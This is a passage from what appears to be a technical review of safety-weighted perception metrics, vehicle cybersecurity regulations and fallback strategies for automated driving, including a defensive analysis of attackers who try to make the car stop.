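These scores can reverse a ranking based on error counts. On one dataset, the CenterPoint pipeline produced more false cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but AB3DMOT's lasted longer and caused about 50% more total lost speed. The measure has a serious weakness because it doesn't account for lanes. About 90% of the missed cars it rated critical on this dataset were not in the vehicle's path.

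Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, score the position of each box from the car's point of view. A good box covers the whole object and is no farther away than the object really is. If the near side of a truck is 20 metres away and the box puts it at 22, the distance part of the score is 20/22, or 0.91. A box that is 2 metres too close loses nothing there. (The printed formula takes a maximum where this description needs a minimum.)

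In an earlier simulation study by the same group, this kind of score correlated more strongly with collision rate than the usual ones did. The correlation was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for NDS (which also counts errors in position and size), and 0.93 for NDS combined with the new measure. Training can use the same idea. When Liao and colleagues trained a driving network with more weight on the near side of objects, its planned paths collided with recorded traffic 30% less often (0.078% instead of 0.111%). Its NDS also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5, so choosing by NDS would have meant rejecting the safer version.

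Their results also help estimate how much a car loses by going back to its own sensors. With LiDAR alone, sharing data with roadside units raised mAP from 57.0 to 67.5, but the gain shrank to 0.7 points on the safety-weighted version because the shared boxes tended to be slightly too far away. With cameras as well, the gain was 7.5 points. Neither figure includes objects completely hidden from the car, which are the main reason for sharing, so the real loss could be much larger.

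Other recent measures involve the planner more directly. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) counts only objects that affect the planned path and treats a box as a miss if it is too far behind the real object. *EPSM* (2025) scores errors in objects and lane markings together, giving dangerous errors more weight, but warns that a good score cannot guarantee a safe vehicle. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) runs a braking controller on 155 simulated routes and counts how often it fails to brake when it should and how often it brakes hard unnecessarily. Those two counts seem the most useful for judging a fallback, since a policy that always stops would do well on the first and badly on the second.

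### What the vehicle rules require

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets binding conditions for approving new vehicle types in the countries that apply it. Manufacturers must build in measures to detect and prevent cyberattacks, keep data for later analysis, monitor vehicles continually after sale and report the results at least once a year. When a threat needs a response, they must deal with it "within a reasonable timeframe". This requirement applies to the company's processes, not to the vehicle's response from one camera frame to the next.

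An annex to the regulation lists threats and countermeasures. Against malicious V2X messages, the vehicle must verify authenticity and integrity. A signature check does this but does not detect false data from certified senders. The regulation partly covers this gap by requiring another appropriate measure wherever the listed one is not sufficient. Against denial of service, the vehicle needs measures to "detect and recover", but the examples are floods and blocked messages, not a single image that overloads a tracker. The regulation sets no maximum false alarm rate and prescribes no driving manoeuvre after an alarm.

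*Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021) describes how a company should manage such risks from a vehicle's design to its disposal. It is not legally mandatory, but Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the UN regulation's requirements correspond closely to it. The standard leaves the choice of technology to the manufacturer.

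ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as a detector that fails in low sun, and explicitly excludes cybersecurity threats. Mud that hides a pedestrian from the camera therefore falls under 21448, while a sticker that does the same falls under 21434. The car often cannot distinguish the two, so engineers need one fallback that is acceptable under both standards, and neither standard's scope specifies what it should be. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is current but under review.

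### An attacker who wants the car to stop

A fallback that stops the car helps attackers whose goal is to stop it. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) describes an attack of this kind, called semantic denial of service. The attacker places objects near the road to make the planner overcautious, so that the car gets stuck or never arrives. The researchers expected real planners to be vulnerable because their designers make them as cautious as possible.

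Adding a monitor can make it easier for an attacker to stop the car. The attacker only needs a crude pattern that the monitor is certain to notice, whereas hiding a pedestrian requires a pattern that fools the detector without alerting the monitor. A more sensitive monitor makes stopping the car easier, and so does a rule that the car must stop after any alarm.

A stationary car does harm even without an attacker. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that robotaxis ran out of power in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, now in 15 US cities, regularly meet situations they have no set response for. Sudden braking is dangerous too. In the tests by Ganiuly and colleagues, false emergency braking left a gap of less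 than 1.2 seconds in 38.7% of affected runs.

The milder responses work much better against this attacker. If the car excludes a suspicious sender, it keeps driving and the attacker gains little, unless the aim was to have an honest car excluded. The car also keeps moving if it returns to its own sensors, although an attacker may want that just before a blind corner.

Slowing down works best if the new speed depends on what the car can still detect. Suppose a pedestrian could step out from behind parked vans 10 metres ahead. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car travelling at about 33 km/h can stop within that distance. Slowing to that speed from 50 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 2.3 seconds, and each 100 metres then takes 3.6 seconds longer, so the attacker causes a small delay instead of blocking the road. The car needs to stop altogether, preferably out of traffic,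 only if its own sensors can no longer detect the road.

An attacker can repeat the trick at every corner. If the car were designed to ignore a monitor after repeated false alarms, the attacker could set off false alarms first and then carry out the real attack. The monitoring that the UN regulation requires offers a slower remedy. Alarms from many cars at the same spot would stand out in the manufacturer's data, and someone could then remove the object, but it would already have delayed the first few cars.
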